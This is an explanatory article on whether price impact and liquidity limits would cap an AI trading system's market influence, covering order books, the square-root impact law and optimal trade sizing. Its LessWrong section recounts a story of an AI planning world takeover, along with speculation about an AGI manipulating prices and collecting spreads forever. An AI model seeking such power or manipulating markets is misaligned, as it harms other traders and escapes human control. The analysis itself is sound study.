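# What price impact and liquidity limits imply about an AI trading system gaining market dominance

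## How trades move prices, and what market dominance would mean

In a financial market, buyers and sellers trade assets such as shares, bonds and currencies, and their competition sets the prices. A trader who correctly predicts a price change can profit by buying before a rise or selling before a fall, and investment funds spend heavily on research to do this better than their rivals. AI systems can do the same work. If one of them forecast prices better than any human fund, could it keep trading on its forecasts and reinvesting the gains until it controlled the financial markets?

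The usual reason to doubt that an AI trading system could dominate markets is that large trades change their own prices. Buying tends to push a price up and selling tends to push it down, and economists call the average move that a trade causes its *price impact*. Because of it, a trader with a good forecast earns less on each dollar as the trade gets bigger. This limits profit, but it may or may not limit the influence an AI could gain over markets or the harm it could do there.

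### The order book

Most stock exchanges run on an order book, which *A Deterministic Limit Order Book Simulator with Hawkes-Driven Order Flow* (2025) defines as a structure holding all outstanding buy and sell orders for an asset, sorted by price and then by time of arrival. A *bid* is a standing order to buy at a stated price, and an *offer* is a standing order to sell at one. The gap between the highest bid and the lowest offer is the *spread*, and the quantity waiting at each price is the *depth*. A trader in a hurry sends a market order, which the exchange matches at once with the best-priced orders on the other side. Here is an invented book for a share worth about $10:

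| Side | Price | Shares waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Offer | $10.05 | 1,000 |
| Offer | $10.03 | 500 |
| Offer | $10.02 | 300 |
| Offer | $10.01 | 200 |
| Bid | $9.99 | 400 |
| Bid | $9.98 | 600 |

A buyer who wants 1,000 shares immediately takes the 200 cheapest at $10.01, then 300 at $10.02, then 500 at $10.03. The buyer pays $10,023 in total, or just over $10.02 a share, compared with $10.01 for someone who buys only 200. The purchase also moves the price. The cheapest remaining offer is $10.05, so the midpoint between the best bid and the best offer has risen from $10.00 to $10.02, and the spread has widened from two cents to six.

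Now suppose the buyer knows that in an hour they can sell any number of these shares at $10.04 (a generous assumption, since selling would push the price back down). A trader's *edge* is the price move that the trader correctly expects and the market does not yet reflect, here four cents. The first 200 shares earn three cents each, the next 300 earn two and the last 500 earn one, for a total of $17. One more share would cost $10.05 and lose a cent, so a buyer with the same forecast and a million dollars would still make only $17. A strategy's *capacity* is the amount of money it can use before price impact eliminates its edge, here about $10,000.

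Real order books can be thin too. *Empirical Limitations on High Frequency Trading Profitability* (2010) gives an example for Microsoft shares, with a bid of $24.062 and an offer of $24.069, in which an order arrives to buy 2,000 shares at no more than $24.08. The order buys 1,700 shares, using up every offer within its limit, and leaves the bid at $24.08 and the offer at $24.09. About $41,000 of buying has raised the midpoint by two cents, or 0.08%. For large US companies, *The endogenous dynamics of markets* (2010) puts the standing orders at any instant at about 1% of a day's trading, and a day's trading at about 0.1% of the company's value. On those figures, a fund that wants to own 1% of a company needs a thousand times the volume of standing orders, which equals ten days of total trading in the shares.

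The orders on display understate how much people are willing to trade. A seller who posts a very large offer risks *adverse selection*, where a better-informed buyer takes the offer just before the price rises. *How markets slowly digest changes in supply and demand* (2008) gives this as a reason why visible *liquidity* (how much people can trade quickly without moving the price much) is so small while a much larger supply stays hidden. Large investors adapt by splitting one big decision, a *metaorder*, into many small orders and waiting for the displayed orders to refill between them. *Quantitative statistical analysis of order-splitting behaviour of individual trading accounts* (2023) supports this account of why traders split their orders, using nine years of records from individual Japanese trading accounts. Splitting makes a large trade cheaper than the visible orders would suggest,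 but price impact still grows roughly with the square root of the metaorder's size.

Many of the standing orders come from *market makers*, firms that continually offer both to buy and to sell and earn the gap between the two prices, called the *spread*. In the mathematical model of *How much market making does a market need?* (2016), adding market makers narrows the spread, and enough of them close it entirely. A trader who expects a price to fall can try to profit by *short selling*, which means borrowing shares and selling them in the hope of buying them back later at a lower price. *Leverage* is trading with borrowed money, which enlarges both gains and losses. A *derivative* is a contract whose value depends on some other asset, such as a commodity or a stock index. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Derivatives and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission* (2025)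 describes contracts on the most heavily traded indexes as highly liquid. These tools let a trader bet in either direction and on a larger scale than its own money would allow, but someone still has to take the other side of every bet.

### Four things dominance could mean

An AI could "dominate" a market by taking most of the trading profit, by handling most of the trades as a market maker between buyers and sellers, by being able to move prices at will, or by controlling the assets themselves, including the votes that come with shares. People who argue about AI and markets often don't say which of these they mean, and the distinction matters because each can occur without the others.

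A market maker that stands on one side of every trade in the invented book above would dominate volume completely but earn a modest income. It makes at most one cent on each ten-dollar share, so a billion dollars of trading brings in at most a million dollars, before losses to better-informed customers. A buyer with $20,073 can move the price by taking every offer in the book. The price is then whatever the next seller asks, but the buyer has probably overpaid. The manager of an index fund, which holds all the shares in an index, may vote a large block of a company's stock without having forecast anything. By contrast, a very profitable fund that closes its positions every evening owns almost nothing overnight.

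Price impact most directly limits trading profit. It also makes assets expensive to acquire quickly, at least for a buyer using its own money. It does much less to stop a system from handling most trades, and a system that aims to move a price does so through price impact. Harm doesn't depend on profit, since a malfunctioning program can lose money while setting off a flash crash, a sudden fall in prices that mostly reverses within minutes or hours.

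### The argument for a natural cap

The case that markets themselves would hold a superior AI in check has four premises:

1. Larger trades get worse prices.
2. The stock of mispricing is finite.
3. Other traders and regulators react.
4. No other route to influence escapes the first three limits.

If all four hold, there is a ceiling on the influence an AI can gain through markets, however good its forecasts.

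The least controversial of these claims is that larger trades get worse prices, and the order book shows why. The theory of fund management relies on the same effect. *The Efficient Market Hypothesis*, a set of lecture slides by Franzoni (2026), summarises a 2004 model by Jonathan Berk and Richard Green in which some fund managers are skilled, but their returns shrink as their funds grow. Investors give the skilled managers more money until the managers' advantage after fees is zero. How steeply an AI's returns would fall as its fund grew remains an open question, and a shallow decline would leave room for a very large fund.

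The idea that mispricing is finite comes from the efficient market hypothesis, which in Eugene Fama's 1970 wording holds that prices fully reflect all available information. If that were exactly true, an AI would have no mispricing to exploit. Hardly anyone believes the exact version, partly because of an argument by Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz that Franzoni also sets out. Research costs money, and nobody would pay for it without some prospect of profit, so some mispricing has to remain. Timmermann and Granger (2002), in *Efficient Market Hypothesis and Forecasting*, make the weaker claim that stable patterns in prices "will self-destruct when discovered by a large number of investors." But a finite amount of mispricing at any one moment doesn't give us a limit on a year's profits unless we also know how quickly new mispricing appears. And if only one AI can detect a pattern, Timmermann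 and Granger's argument doesn't show that the pattern would disappear. The finance newsletter Capital Gains describes a trading signal as generally a sign that some other participant is making an error, which suggests that the rate of new mispricing depends on how long other people keep making errors, and on what scale.

*The Limits of AI Trading* (Dou, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026) models how traders react to one another in a market where AI traders learn by trial and error from prices alone, while human traders also receive private signals about what the asset is worth. The most sophisticated humans always earn more than the AI traders. They work out what the AI will infer from prices and hold back their own trades in response. The AI traders all converge on the same strategy, so their combined orders move the price against them all. These are real mechanisms, but the result depends on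 the AI having no private signal. A system that read company filings or satellite images better than any analyst would have the kind of advantage that the model gives the humans. Regulators can react as well, for instance by capping the size of a position.

The last premise is that influence comes only from what an AI earns by forecasting prices and trading on the forecasts, or from activities subject to the same restrictions. Bad prices for big trades, scarce mispricing and hostile reactions restrict those earnings, but the argument needs this premise to conclude that they also limit influence. Market making, manipulation and managing other people's money may be exceptions. A single exception would break the argument, even if everything it says about trading profit were correct.

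### Exhaustible gradients

A discussion on LessWrong, an online forum with a long-running interest in AI risk, illustrates the disagreement over how much an AI could earn. It followed a story, *potential bottlenecks to taking over the world*, in which an AI called Pinky explains to its owner why taking over the world would need at least 15 years. Pinky gives the stock market only a minor role because it is "not that inefficient" and the two of them have little money to start with. In Pinky's plan, most of the early income comes from replacing call centres, advertising and the software industry. The story is deliberately set in a world where extra thinking power solves less than one might hope, and its author did not believe that the real world is like that.

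A commenter objected that an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do the whole range of human intellectual work, could make far more from trading, perhaps 2% a day. Another replied that the stock market has "exhaustible gradients." On this view, only a limited number of opportunities beat the market, and only so many shares are for sale at a favourable price. Buying the underpriced shares moves their price to its efficient level. The effect grows with the amount of money involved, so the second commenter called successful hedge funds (lightly regulated investment funds for wealthy clients) victims of their own success.

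The reply was that the efficient market hypothesis covers only opportunities that current tools can exploit. An AGI with access to the data of an intelligence agency or a large technology company might work out who is in a drug trial and how they are doing, and so know the result before it is public. The sceptic accepted the example but noted that if the drug company's stock trades at $10 and will be worth $20 once the results come out, there is a finite number of shares to buy between those two prices, and buying them drives the price to $20. The other side did not dispute this, but argued that an AGI can add computing power, which a hedge fund with a fixed staff cannot easily do, and keep searching for other underpriced stocks. The opportunities would run out only when the whole market operated at something like the AGI's level, and by then the AGI would probably account for a large share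 of all trading.

The two sides agree about the drug company but disagree about how many more such companies there are. If each discovery earned $20 million, an AI would need 50 a year to make a billion dollars. The sceptic doubted that there were nearly enough for profits to grow in proportion to intelligence, since most price changes are random or follow patterns that no algorithm can find. The commenter who replied distinguished intelligence from capacity, saying that two hedge funds with ten employees each get twice the results of one, even though neither is cleverer than the other. The commenter gave no figures, and the claim holds only if the funds find different opportunities, because two funds that find the same underpriced stock compete for the same shares.

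One strategy in the thread fits neither position well. Some funds research a financially weak company, sell its shares short and then publish their findings. The announcement makes the price fall, so the fund partly creates the move it profits from and doesn't have to rely on price changes that would have happened anyway. A commenter thought an AGI could do this extremely well.

### Efficient relative to whom?

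Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for warning that AI far more intelligent than people would be extremely dangerous, treats a market's efficiency as relative to an observer. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, an article in an online reference work on AI, defines estimates as efficient relative to you if you cannot predict in which direction they will be wrong. Stock prices are often wrong in hindsight, but they are efficient relative to nearly everyone because hardly anyone can tell beforehand whether they are too high or too low. On Yudkowsky's account, a superintelligence, an AI much better than any human at every kind of thinking, might foresee price movements that no fund manager can, so the failure of most human professionals to beat the market is weak evidence about what such a system could do.

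Yudkowsky still treats the profit from any one piece of knowledge as limited. *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, an online supplement on the If Anyone Builds It website to a book he wrote with Nate Soares, describes a hypothetical hedge fund that hears of Super Mario before anyone else in finance. The fund rushes to buy shares in Nintendo, and its own buying raises the price until it can make no more profit from the knowledge.

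Hasanhodzic, Lo and Viola (2009), in *A Computational View of Market Efficiency*, make the relative notion exact. They call a market efficient with respect to a given amount of computing resources, such as time or memory, if no strategy using only those resources can make a profit. They prove that for any amount of memory, there is a market where traders with that much memory cannot profit but traders with slightly more can. In the simplest case, price moves come in groups of three, each either +1 or −1. A fair coin decides the first two, and the third is their product. To a trader who remembers only the latest move, every move looks like a coin toss. A trader who remembers the last two can multiply them to predict every third move, and breaks even on average on the rest.

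More computing power can therefore reveal profits that were invisible before, though it may be an expensive way to find them. *Markets are efficient if and only if P = NP* (2010) stresses that the difficulty of finding the best strategy grows exponentially with the length of price history it uses. A trader may also run out of data before running out of computing power. If the trader records only whether a price rose or fell each day, there are about a million possible 20-day histories, and at about 250 trading days a year, seeing each of them once would take more than 4,000 years. An AI would have to look beyond past prices, as in the drug-trial example. *Pragmatic Information, Computation, and the Efficient Market Hypothesis* (Weinberger, 2026) also defines efficiency relative to a participant's computing ability. It describes a trade-off between how much useful information a trader extracts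 and how long the extraction takes, and concludes that markets normally look efficient to their participants.

Hasanhodzic and colleagues also found that, in some of their markets, a trader with a long memory earns more after a short-memory trader has been active than it could have earned in the original market. The short-memory trader's orders disturb the price pattern and create new opportunities. The model is too simple to show how many dollars are at stake, since traders act one after another, there are no trading costs, and a correct guess counts the same whatever the size of the move. It does show that mispricing need not be a fixed supply that a superior trader uses up, because less capable traders can keep adding to it as long as they trade. One of the LessWrong commenters expected them to stop, because an AI that predicted prices well enough would take so much money from short-term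 traders that people would become afraid to trade for anything except the long term. The commenter thought the AI could then "collect the spread on every economic trade forever", and that the spread would be wide.

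## How much a large order moves the price

Even when a trader splits a metaorder into small pieces, the price drifts against the trader while the pieces go through. Researchers have measured this drift in shares, futures, options and Bitcoin, and its average size follows nearly the same formula in all of them:

I = c σ √(Q/V)

Here I is the price move from just before the first piece to just after the last, Q is the size of the metaorder, V is the amount of the asset traded in a day, σ is the asset's daily volatility (roughly, how far its price moves in a typical day), and c is a constant near 1. Economists call this formula the *square-root law*.

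### What the law means for a big buyer

Suppose that investors trade $1 billion of a company's shares a day, that σ is 2%, and that c is 0.84, which is about the average for stocks in Tokyo. The formula then gives these figures:

| Order | Share of daily volume | Price move | Average extra price paid | Total cost of impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 1% | 0.17% | 0.11% | $11,200 |
| $40 million | 4% | 0.34% | 0.22% | $89,600 |
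| $160 million | 16% | 0.67% | 0.45% | $717,000 |
| $250 million | 25% | 0.84% | 0.56% | $1.4 million |

The average extra price is two-thirds of the final move because the price rises fastest at the start. Bouchaud, Mastromatteo and Tóth (2026) point out in *On Bonart's interpretation of the Square-Root Impact Law* that the price move also grows with the square root of the amount bought while the order is under way, so a buyer who is a quarter of the way through has already caused half of the move. Quadrupling an order doubles the price move and applies it to four times as many shares, so the dollar cost rises eightfold, as it does between each of the first three rows.

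Price impact grows more slowly with order size under the square-root law than in Albert Kyle's classic model of informed trading, where it is proportional to size. If impact were proportional and the first row were correct, the $250 million order would move the price by 4.2% instead of 0.84%. Under the square-root law, a fund that puts a hundred times as much money into a trade pays ten times as much per dollar in price impact.

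Bouchaud explains in the online article *The Square-Root Law of Market Impact* that an order's impact barely depends on its schedule, as long as the participation rate (the trader's share of all trading while the order is under way) is not too large. Bouchaud and colleagues compare two orders of the same size, one executed at 0.1% of market volume and the other ten times faster, at 1%, and the two have essentially the same impact. The formula gives the same impact even for orders that last several days, because volume grows in proportion to time and volatility with its square root, so the two effects cancel. At the values in the table, a purchase equal to ten days' worth of trading in the shares would raise the price by about 5.3%, whether it took three months or a year. Such a purchase is far beyond the range in which anyone has tested the law, so the figure is only a rough guide.

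The formula describes the average impact over many orders. Bouchaud and colleagues cite an estimate that this average is about a third of the size of the random variation of single orders around it. A buyer will therefore often see the price fall during a purchase, and can measure its own impact only by averaging over many trades.

### Every account on the Tokyo Stock Exchange

To test the law, researchers need records that show which small orders came from the same trader. Public data don't include this, so many of the early estimates came from banks and funds that studied their own orders. Researchers tried to find the exponent, the power to which Q/V is raised. It is 0.5 for a square root and 1 for simple proportion. The results ranged from about 0.4 to 0.7, including 0.6 from about 29,500 Citigroup orders in US shares and 0.5 from a million Bitcoin orders. Nobody could tell whether the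 exponent differed between markets or whether the samples were too small and unusual to measure it precisely.

Yuki Sato and Kiyoshi Kanazawa, the Kyoto University physicists behind the earlier study of order splitting in Japan, answered this for one large exchange in a survey published in 2025. They had the complete record of orders on the Tokyo Stock Exchange from January 2012 to November 2019, with codes identifying each trading account. The records don't include traders' intentions, so Sato and Kanazawa treated an unbroken run of market orders in one direction, by one trader in one stock on one day, as a single metaorder. If a trader bought 10, 10, 1 and 5 shares, then sold 3, 2 and 1, then bought 100, they counted a purchase of 26, a sale of 6 and a purchase of 100. They estimated the law from metaorders that took longer than a minute. A fund that buys for a week, or through several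 brokers, appears in these data as several smaller orders or traders.

The study covers only stocks with more than 100,000 metaorders. The exchange reshuffled its account codes in September 2015, so the study analyses the years before and after separately, with 942 stocks in the earlier period and 1,357 in the later one. The mean exponent across the 2,299 estimates, which include many companies twice, was 0.489.

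The individual estimates were more scattered. In *Order Splitting and Liquidity Replenishment Are Jointly Necessary for the Square-Root Law*, Zhou, Chen and Wei (2026) give their range as 0.2 to 0.7 and attribute it to differences in trading rules, types of investor and regulation. But even a universal law would produce some scatter, because each stock has a limited number of orders and prices are noisy. To check how much, Sato and Kanazawa kept the real timing of every metaorder, assigned the directions at random, and simulated price moves from a law with an exponent of exactly one half, plus random noise. They then estimated the exponent from the simulated data in the same way, and concluded that the real exponents equal one half within statistical error. Statistical error seems the better explanation for the scatter, since all the stocks trade on the same exchange under much the same rules.

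The survey is also evidence against two well-known models in which the impact exponent varies from stock to stock. Xavier Gabaix and colleagues tied it to the sizes of metaorders, and J. Doyne Farmer and colleagues tied it to the number of pieces in each. Both models start from a tail exponent, which measures how quickly large orders become rare. With a tail exponent of 1.5, orders at least four times as large are eight times as rare. In each model, the impact exponent is the tail exponent minus one. The American Physical Society reports a tail exponent close to 1.5 for metaorders in Tokyo, so the models are about right for a typical stock. But they also imply that a stock with a tail exponent of 1.8 should have an impact exponent of 0.8, whereas Sato and Kanazawa found that the impact exponent stayed near one half even though tail exponents varied between stocks.

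Evidence from the United States is thinner. Vasaikar (2026), in *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact*, used 178 trading days of public order data for Apple shares, from December 2024 to August 2025. The data do not identify traders, so Vasaikar looked for stretches of at least a minute in which buying clearly outweighed selling, or the reverse, and treated each stretch as a metaorder. The first 20 days contained 1,012 such stretches. The estimated exponent was 0.50, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.32 to 0.66, which excludes impact proportional to order size but allows a range of other curves. The constant c was 0.69. Vasaikar also gives a corrected value of 0.34, because this method can merge several people's orders into one and roughly doubles the constant. The averages used in the fit cover only orders of about 0.1% to 0.7% of a day's volume. The Apple results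 agree with those from Tokyo, but they are weak evidence of what a single large buyer would pay, because the method cannot distinguish one large buyer from many small ones.

### Differences between traders

Sato and Kanazawa fitted the law separately to 1,293 active traders and found no detectable difference in the exponent, which was again one half within statistical error. If some traders could avoid price impact through skill, their exponents might have been different. The constant c did differ between traders.

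A trader who halves c halves the cost of every order, or can buy four times as much for the same price move. An AI might lower its c by timing its small orders better than anyone else. But if it resembled the traders in Tokyo, it could not change how the cost grows with order size. Each quadrupling of its orders would still multiply the dollar cost by eight.

The survey shows that the square-root law holds across many busy trading accounts, but it doesn't show that the law holds for the best forecasters among them. The data don't measure how good anyone's forecasts were, and some of the accounts belong to brokers, who carry out orders for many clients whose forecasts vary in quality. To qualify as active, a trader needed at least 10,000 metaorders in one stock within about four years, an average of about ten per trading day. Sato and Kanazawa also defined traders separately for each stock,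 so a firm that is active in Toyota and in the telecoms company NTT counts as two traders, and some of the variation in c may come from differences between stocks.

Records from the 2010s cannot include a trader much better than all of its rivals. *Diffusive in plain sight* (Bonart, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect such a trader to face a different law of price impact. In its theory, other traders adapt to the pattern of orders that each persistent strategy produces, so past impact may be a useless guide when a trader adopts a new style or commits much more capital. The theory also implies that impact becomes closer to proportional to order size for traders with strong short-term information. If it became fully proportional, quadrupling an order would multiply its cost by sixteen, and a very good forecaster would have less capacity than the square-root law suggests. However, other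 researchers dispute how Bonart derives the law.

### Why a square root?

Whether a superior forecaster would face the usual price impact depends partly on why the square-root law holds. There is no consensus about this, according to *The Subtle Interplay between Square-root Impact, Order Imbalance & Volatility* (Maitrier and Bouchaud, 2026), which describes two opposite views. In one, buying raises a price because buyers tend to know something, and the price moves as their knowledge spreads. In the other, trading itself moves prices, whatever people's reasons for it. *What the Tokyo data cornucopia reveals about market impact*, a column on Risk.net, allows for both, describing price impact as the way both private information and random noise get into prices. If impact comes from information, an AI with a reputation for being right could expect its orders to move prices more than other people's,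 at least where others could recognise them. If impact is mechanical, its orders would move prices as much as anyone else's.

The best-known mechanical explanation of the square-root law is the theory of *latent liquidity*, the buying and selling that people would do at other prices but have not yet entered in the order book. Few people are waiting to sell just above the current price, because most who were willing to sell there already have. More sellers appear as the price rises. If the number of shares for sale at each price grows in proportion to its distance from the current price, then a price rise twice as large covers twice the range of prices, with twice as many shares at each price on average, and so four times as many shares in total. Buying four times as many shares therefore raises the price by twice as much, as the square-root law predicts.

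In its standard form, the theory produces the square root at the order sizes seen in practice only if slow investors, who keep trading in the same direction for longer than a session, account for about one three-hundredth of trading. But in *The “double” square-root law*, Maitrier, Loeper and colleagues (2025) found that slow traders were responsible for about half of the volume of market orders in the Tokyo records.

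Maitrier and colleagues propose keeping the idea but applying it to each small order instead. They found that a single small order moves the price in proportion to the square root of its size, once the market has had time to adjust. This happens even when the order is too small to use up the shares at the best price and so has no immediate effect. They suggest that the market maker who fills the order passes the position on to another market maker, and so on, until the price has moved far enough to attract someone who wants to hold the position. The effect of each small order then fades with the square root of time, so it halves when the elapsed time quadruples.

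The two square roots together give the law for a whole metaorder. If a trader sends equal pieces at regular intervals, the latest piece has its full effect, the one before it 1/√2 of that effect, the one before that 1/√3, and so on. These effects add up to about 8.6 times the effect of one piece for 25 pieces and about 18.6 times for 100 pieces, so four times as many pieces have roughly twice the impact.

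To test whether the trader's identity matters, Maitrier and colleagues randomly shuffled the account codes, leaving the orders and prices unchanged. They then assembled metaorders from the shuffled data using the same rule as before. No trader had planned these metaorders, yet their impact followed the same square-root curve as that of the real ones. The paper also mentions an unpublished 2010 experiment in which researchers sent completely random orders to the market, and these moved prices much like any others.

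Both results fit a mechanical explanation and are hard to reconcile with theories in which other traders detect a particular large order and react to it. They are weaker evidence against a milder form of the information view. If market makers cannot see who is trading, they have to treat every order as having the average chance of coming from an informed trader. Random and shuffled orders would then move prices as much as real ones, but everyone's impact would still depend on how much informed trading there was. On this reading, an anonymous AI would at first pay the same as everyone else and raise the cost for all traders as its share of trading grew.

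Bonart starts from the fact that price changes are nearly impossible to predict from past prices. If this is true of a market both with and without a certain trader, Bonart argues, the difference between the two prices, which is the trader's impact, must also consist of unpredictable steps, at least if the trader has no special information. Random steps add up slowly. A person who steps forward for heads and back for tails is typically about 10 steps from the start after 100 coin tosses and about 20 after 400. Impact would likewise grow with the square root of the number of trades.

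Bouchaud and colleagues at the Paris hedge fund Capital Fund Management published a critique in October 2026. Their main objection is that the coin-tosser is as likely to end up behind the start as ahead of it, so the average position is zero, whereas the square-root law describes an average price rise caused by buying. They argue that coin-tossing could explain this rise only if market participants somehow detected that a large purchase had begun. Suppose the buyer accounts for 1% of trades. Over 10,000 trades, the buyer makes 100 purchases, which are hard to distinguish from chance because chance alone typically produces an imbalance of about 100 between purchases and sales. In real markets, where buy orders tend to follow buy orders, they calculate that detection could take about a million trades, or 50 days for a stock with 20,000 trades a day.

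In a version of the paper dated later that month, Bonart stresses that nobody has to identify the trader. Arbitrageurs (traders who profit from predictable price patterns) only have to remove whatever patterns a persistent strategy creates over its lifetime. Bonart also derives the average impact of a metaorder when the trader's purchases and sales follow a stable random process. Bouchaud and colleagues think that, at least on one reading of the theory, this leads to the testable prediction that the impact of a metaorder placed long after the trader's previous one should not follow the square-root law. Their fund's records do not seem to support this, but they are still re-examining the data.

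The critique gives its own argument for the square-root law. Suppose a day's trading consists of 100 equal metaorders, each randomly a buy or a sell, and c is 1. Under the square-root law, each moves the price by a tenth of the daily volatility. Because the moves are random, many cancel out, and the net move is typically ten times the size of one move, or one full day's volatility. If the same volume were split into 400 metaorders, each would move the price by a twentieth of the daily volatility, and the net move would typically be twenty times that, which is again one day's volatility. If impact were proportional to size, the net move would typically be a tenth of the daily volatility with 100 metaorders and a twentieth with 400. Only the square root keeps metaorders' share of volatility the same regardless of their number. Bouchaud and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot yet explain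 why that share should stay the same.

Zhou and colleagues built an artificial market from which they could remove one ingredient at a time. It contained 20 institutions that split their orders, a few market makers, hundreds of small investors and occasional bursts of news. In the 20 simulated stocks used in these experiments, the exponent was 0.549. It fell to 0.324 when the institutions stopped splitting their orders, and to 0.386 without market makers to refill the book. Other changes, such as adding traders who follow trends or reducing the number of small investors, made little difference. These results come from a model, and real markets may produce the law in other ways. But if the model is right about market makers, an AI could not rely on the square-root law in a market they had left.

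### Very small orders, very large ones and unusual days

For very small orders, some studies find that impact is proportional to size, and in some Tokyo stocks it hardly depends on size at all. For a trader with billions to invest, the impact of very large orders matters much more, but there is little evidence about it.

Bouchaud and colleagues describe the law as observed for orders of up to roughly a tenth of daily volume. In the Tokyo data of Maitrier and colleagues, most metaorders are between 0.1% and 1% of session volume (they treat morning and afternoon sessions as separate days), and orders of 10% are relatively rare. Traders typically split orders of up to 1% into about ten pieces, and an order of 10% takes around 90 minutes, which implies a participation rate of about 15%. The last two rows of the table above, at 16% and 25% of daily volume, are therefore extrapolations.

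The limited data on the largest orders suggest that impact levels off. Maitrier and colleagues found that the price stops following the square root after about 50 pieces and rises more slowly. They give two possible explanations besides a discount for the biggest traders. Traders may go ahead with a very large purchase only when they can see plenty of shares for sale, in which case a buyer who could not wait for such a moment would pay more. Or other people may notice a very large order and sell to the buyer. An AI could benefit from these extra sellers, but only while they did not suspect that it knew something they didn't.

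The formula becomes hard to interpret at very high participation rates because it treats volume and volatility as independent of the trader. A system that did half of all the trading in a stock would produce much of both. Orders that last for months raise a similar problem. Bonart estimates that a trader who steadily accounted for 1% to 2% of a typical stock's volume could push its price 0.5% to 2% away from where it would otherwise be before the theory broke down, and expects opposing forces to take over around that point.

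Sato and Kanazawa also left out days when a stock hit the exchange's daily price limit or the exchange interrupted trading after a sudden price change, because major news usually causes such moves. Their results therefore describe fairly normal conditions, and impact during a crash can be very different.

### After the order ends

Once a buyer stops, the price usually falls part of the way back. The part of the impact that disappears was a temporary effect of the buyer's own demand, and the rest is a lasting change in the price. Bouchaud and colleagues report that the price typically settles above its starting point but well below its peak. They also report that it returns close to where it began when the buyer had no special information, though not all the evidence agrees on this.

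Theories also differ on how much of the impact is permanent. Farmer and colleagues assumed that the final price equals the average price the buyer paid, so that the sellers break even. If the impact grows with the square root of the amount bought, two-thirds of the peak impact is then permanent. In Kyle's model all of it is permanent, because the price moves only as far as the information in the order justifies. Bouchaud and colleagues argue that Bonart's theory, in its pure form, also makes all of the impact permanent, which does not match the data. Bonart maintains that the theory is compatible with the decay other researchers have observed.

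If a stock's price reliably fell after every large purchase, traders could easily profit by selling at the right moment, and such patterns rarely last. Maitrier and Bouchaud argue that prices don't follow this pattern because large orders tend to come in groups. When one fund finishes buying, others are often still buying the same stock, and their purchases offset the fall. In their model, this is enough to keep the overall price unpredictable, even though the effect of each order fades.

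A large buyer can look richer than it is until the price impact decays. In the $250 million example, the price ends 0.84% above its starting point, and the buyer pays an average of 0.56% above that starting point. At the closing price, the account shows a gain of about $700,000, even if the buyer chose the stock at random. If the price then drifts all the way back, the buyer has lost $1.4 million. If the buyer correctly expected the shares to rise by 3%, however, the price should keep rising after the order is complete.

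## How much a better forecaster can earn from one mispricing

A buyer who correctly expects a share to rise by 3% can use the square-root law to calculate the order size beyond which buying more would not increase the profit. Researchers have checked the law for orders of up to about a tenth of a day's volume.

### The best size for a trade

Let α be the trader's edge as a percentage of the current price, and let Q and V be the order and the daily volume in dollars. Each dollar of the order gains α, minus the average extra price paid, which is two-thirds of the final price move. So

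profit = Q (α − ⅔ c σ √(Q/V)).

A bigger order earns less per dollar on more dollars. The profit is greatest when the last dollar of buying earns nothing, because the trader has by then pushed the price all the way to the forecast value. This happens when c σ √(Q/V) equals α, which gives a best size of

Q* = V (α / cσ)².

At this size the average purchase uses up two-thirds of the edge and the trader keeps one third, so the profit is αQ*/3, or Vα³/(3c²σ²). For a share with $10 billion of daily trading, σ of 2% and c of 0.84, the formulas give these figures:

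| Edge | Best trade | Share of daily volume | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $35 million | 0.35% | $12,000 |
| 0.5% | $890 million | 8.9% | $1.5 million |
| 1% | $3.5 billion | 35% | $12 million |
| 2% | $14 billion | 142% | $94 million |

Only the first two rows fall in the range where the law is well supported. The order in the last row equals 1.4 days of all trading in the share. At a participation rate of 10%, the order for a 1% edge would take about three and a half days, and the trade would depend on nobody else finding the mispricing in that time.

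The profits are sensitive to how one measures σ. The value of c comes from the Tokyo survey. The survey's preprint, Sato and Kanazawa's *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?* (2024), defines a day's volatility as the gap between the highest and lowest price, whereas many people use the standard deviation of daily returns. If a price moves at random, the gap is typically about 1.6 times the standard deviation. A share with a standard deviation of 2% would therefore have a σ of about 3.2% in the formula, and a 1% edge would earn $4.6 million instead of $12 million. Profits are equally sensitive to c, so a trader who halved it through better execution would make four times as much from the same forecast.

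### What the formula assumes

The calculation assumes that the price later settles at the forecast value without further buying by the trader. The trader's buying has already pushed the price there, so the paper profit lasts only if others come to agree with the forecast before the effect of that buying fades.

This calculation also assumes that selling the shares has no price impact. If the sale has the same impact as the purchase, the impact cost of an order of any given size doubles, the best order is a quarter of the size, and the profit on a 1% edge falls from $12 million to $3 million. *Markets Are Not Random, They Are Hard to Predict* (2026) lists financing costs, risk limits and competition from traders with the same idea as further limits on profit. It also notes that a trade that is profitable on average can still fail if interim losses lead lenders or investors to withdraw their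 money.

*The Cost of Misspecifying Price Impact* (Hey, Bouchaud and colleagues, 2023) uses a more realistic model in which impact starts to fade while the trader is still buying. The best order again grows with the square of α/σ, and a trader with a long-lasting forecast again spends two-thirds of the edge on impact. If impact were proportional to order size, the trader would spend only half. A forecast that will soon be out of date calls for faster and more expensive trading than one that stays useful for a month.

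They mainly study what happens when a trader gets the impact model wrong. They find that overestimating the cost of large trades reduces profits, while underestimating it can turn a good forecast into a loss. The simple formula above shows the same pattern for errors about the edge itself. A trader who believes its edge is half its true size buys a quarter of the best amount and still makes half of the maximum profit. If it overestimates its edge by 50%, it makes nothing, and if it believes its edge is double the true size, it loses four times the maximum profit. An AI therefore needs to make good forecasts and also know how good they are.

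An AI trading system needs to know how quickly its price impact fades, which is hard to learn from data. Hey and colleagues fitted their model to about 190,000 futures orders that the hedge fund Capital Fund Management placed between 2012 and 2022. A tenfold error in that speed hardly changed how well the model fitted past prices, but it can have a large effect on profits.

### Accuracy pays more than money

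According to the formula, the profit from a mispricing grows with the cube of the edge. Doubling the edge doubles the gain per dollar and quadruples the amount worth trading, so the profit rises eightfold. Raising the edge tenfold, from 0.1% to 1% in the table, multiplies the profit by a thousand.

Price impact causes diminishing returns to money, since a fund that has already bought the most profitable amount of a share gains nothing from having more cash. But a fund that forecasts twice as well earns far more than twice as much from the same share. Price impact therefore gives less support than it seems to for the sceptic's argument, in the online discussion of AI and drug trials, that doubling an AI's intelligence would not double its results.

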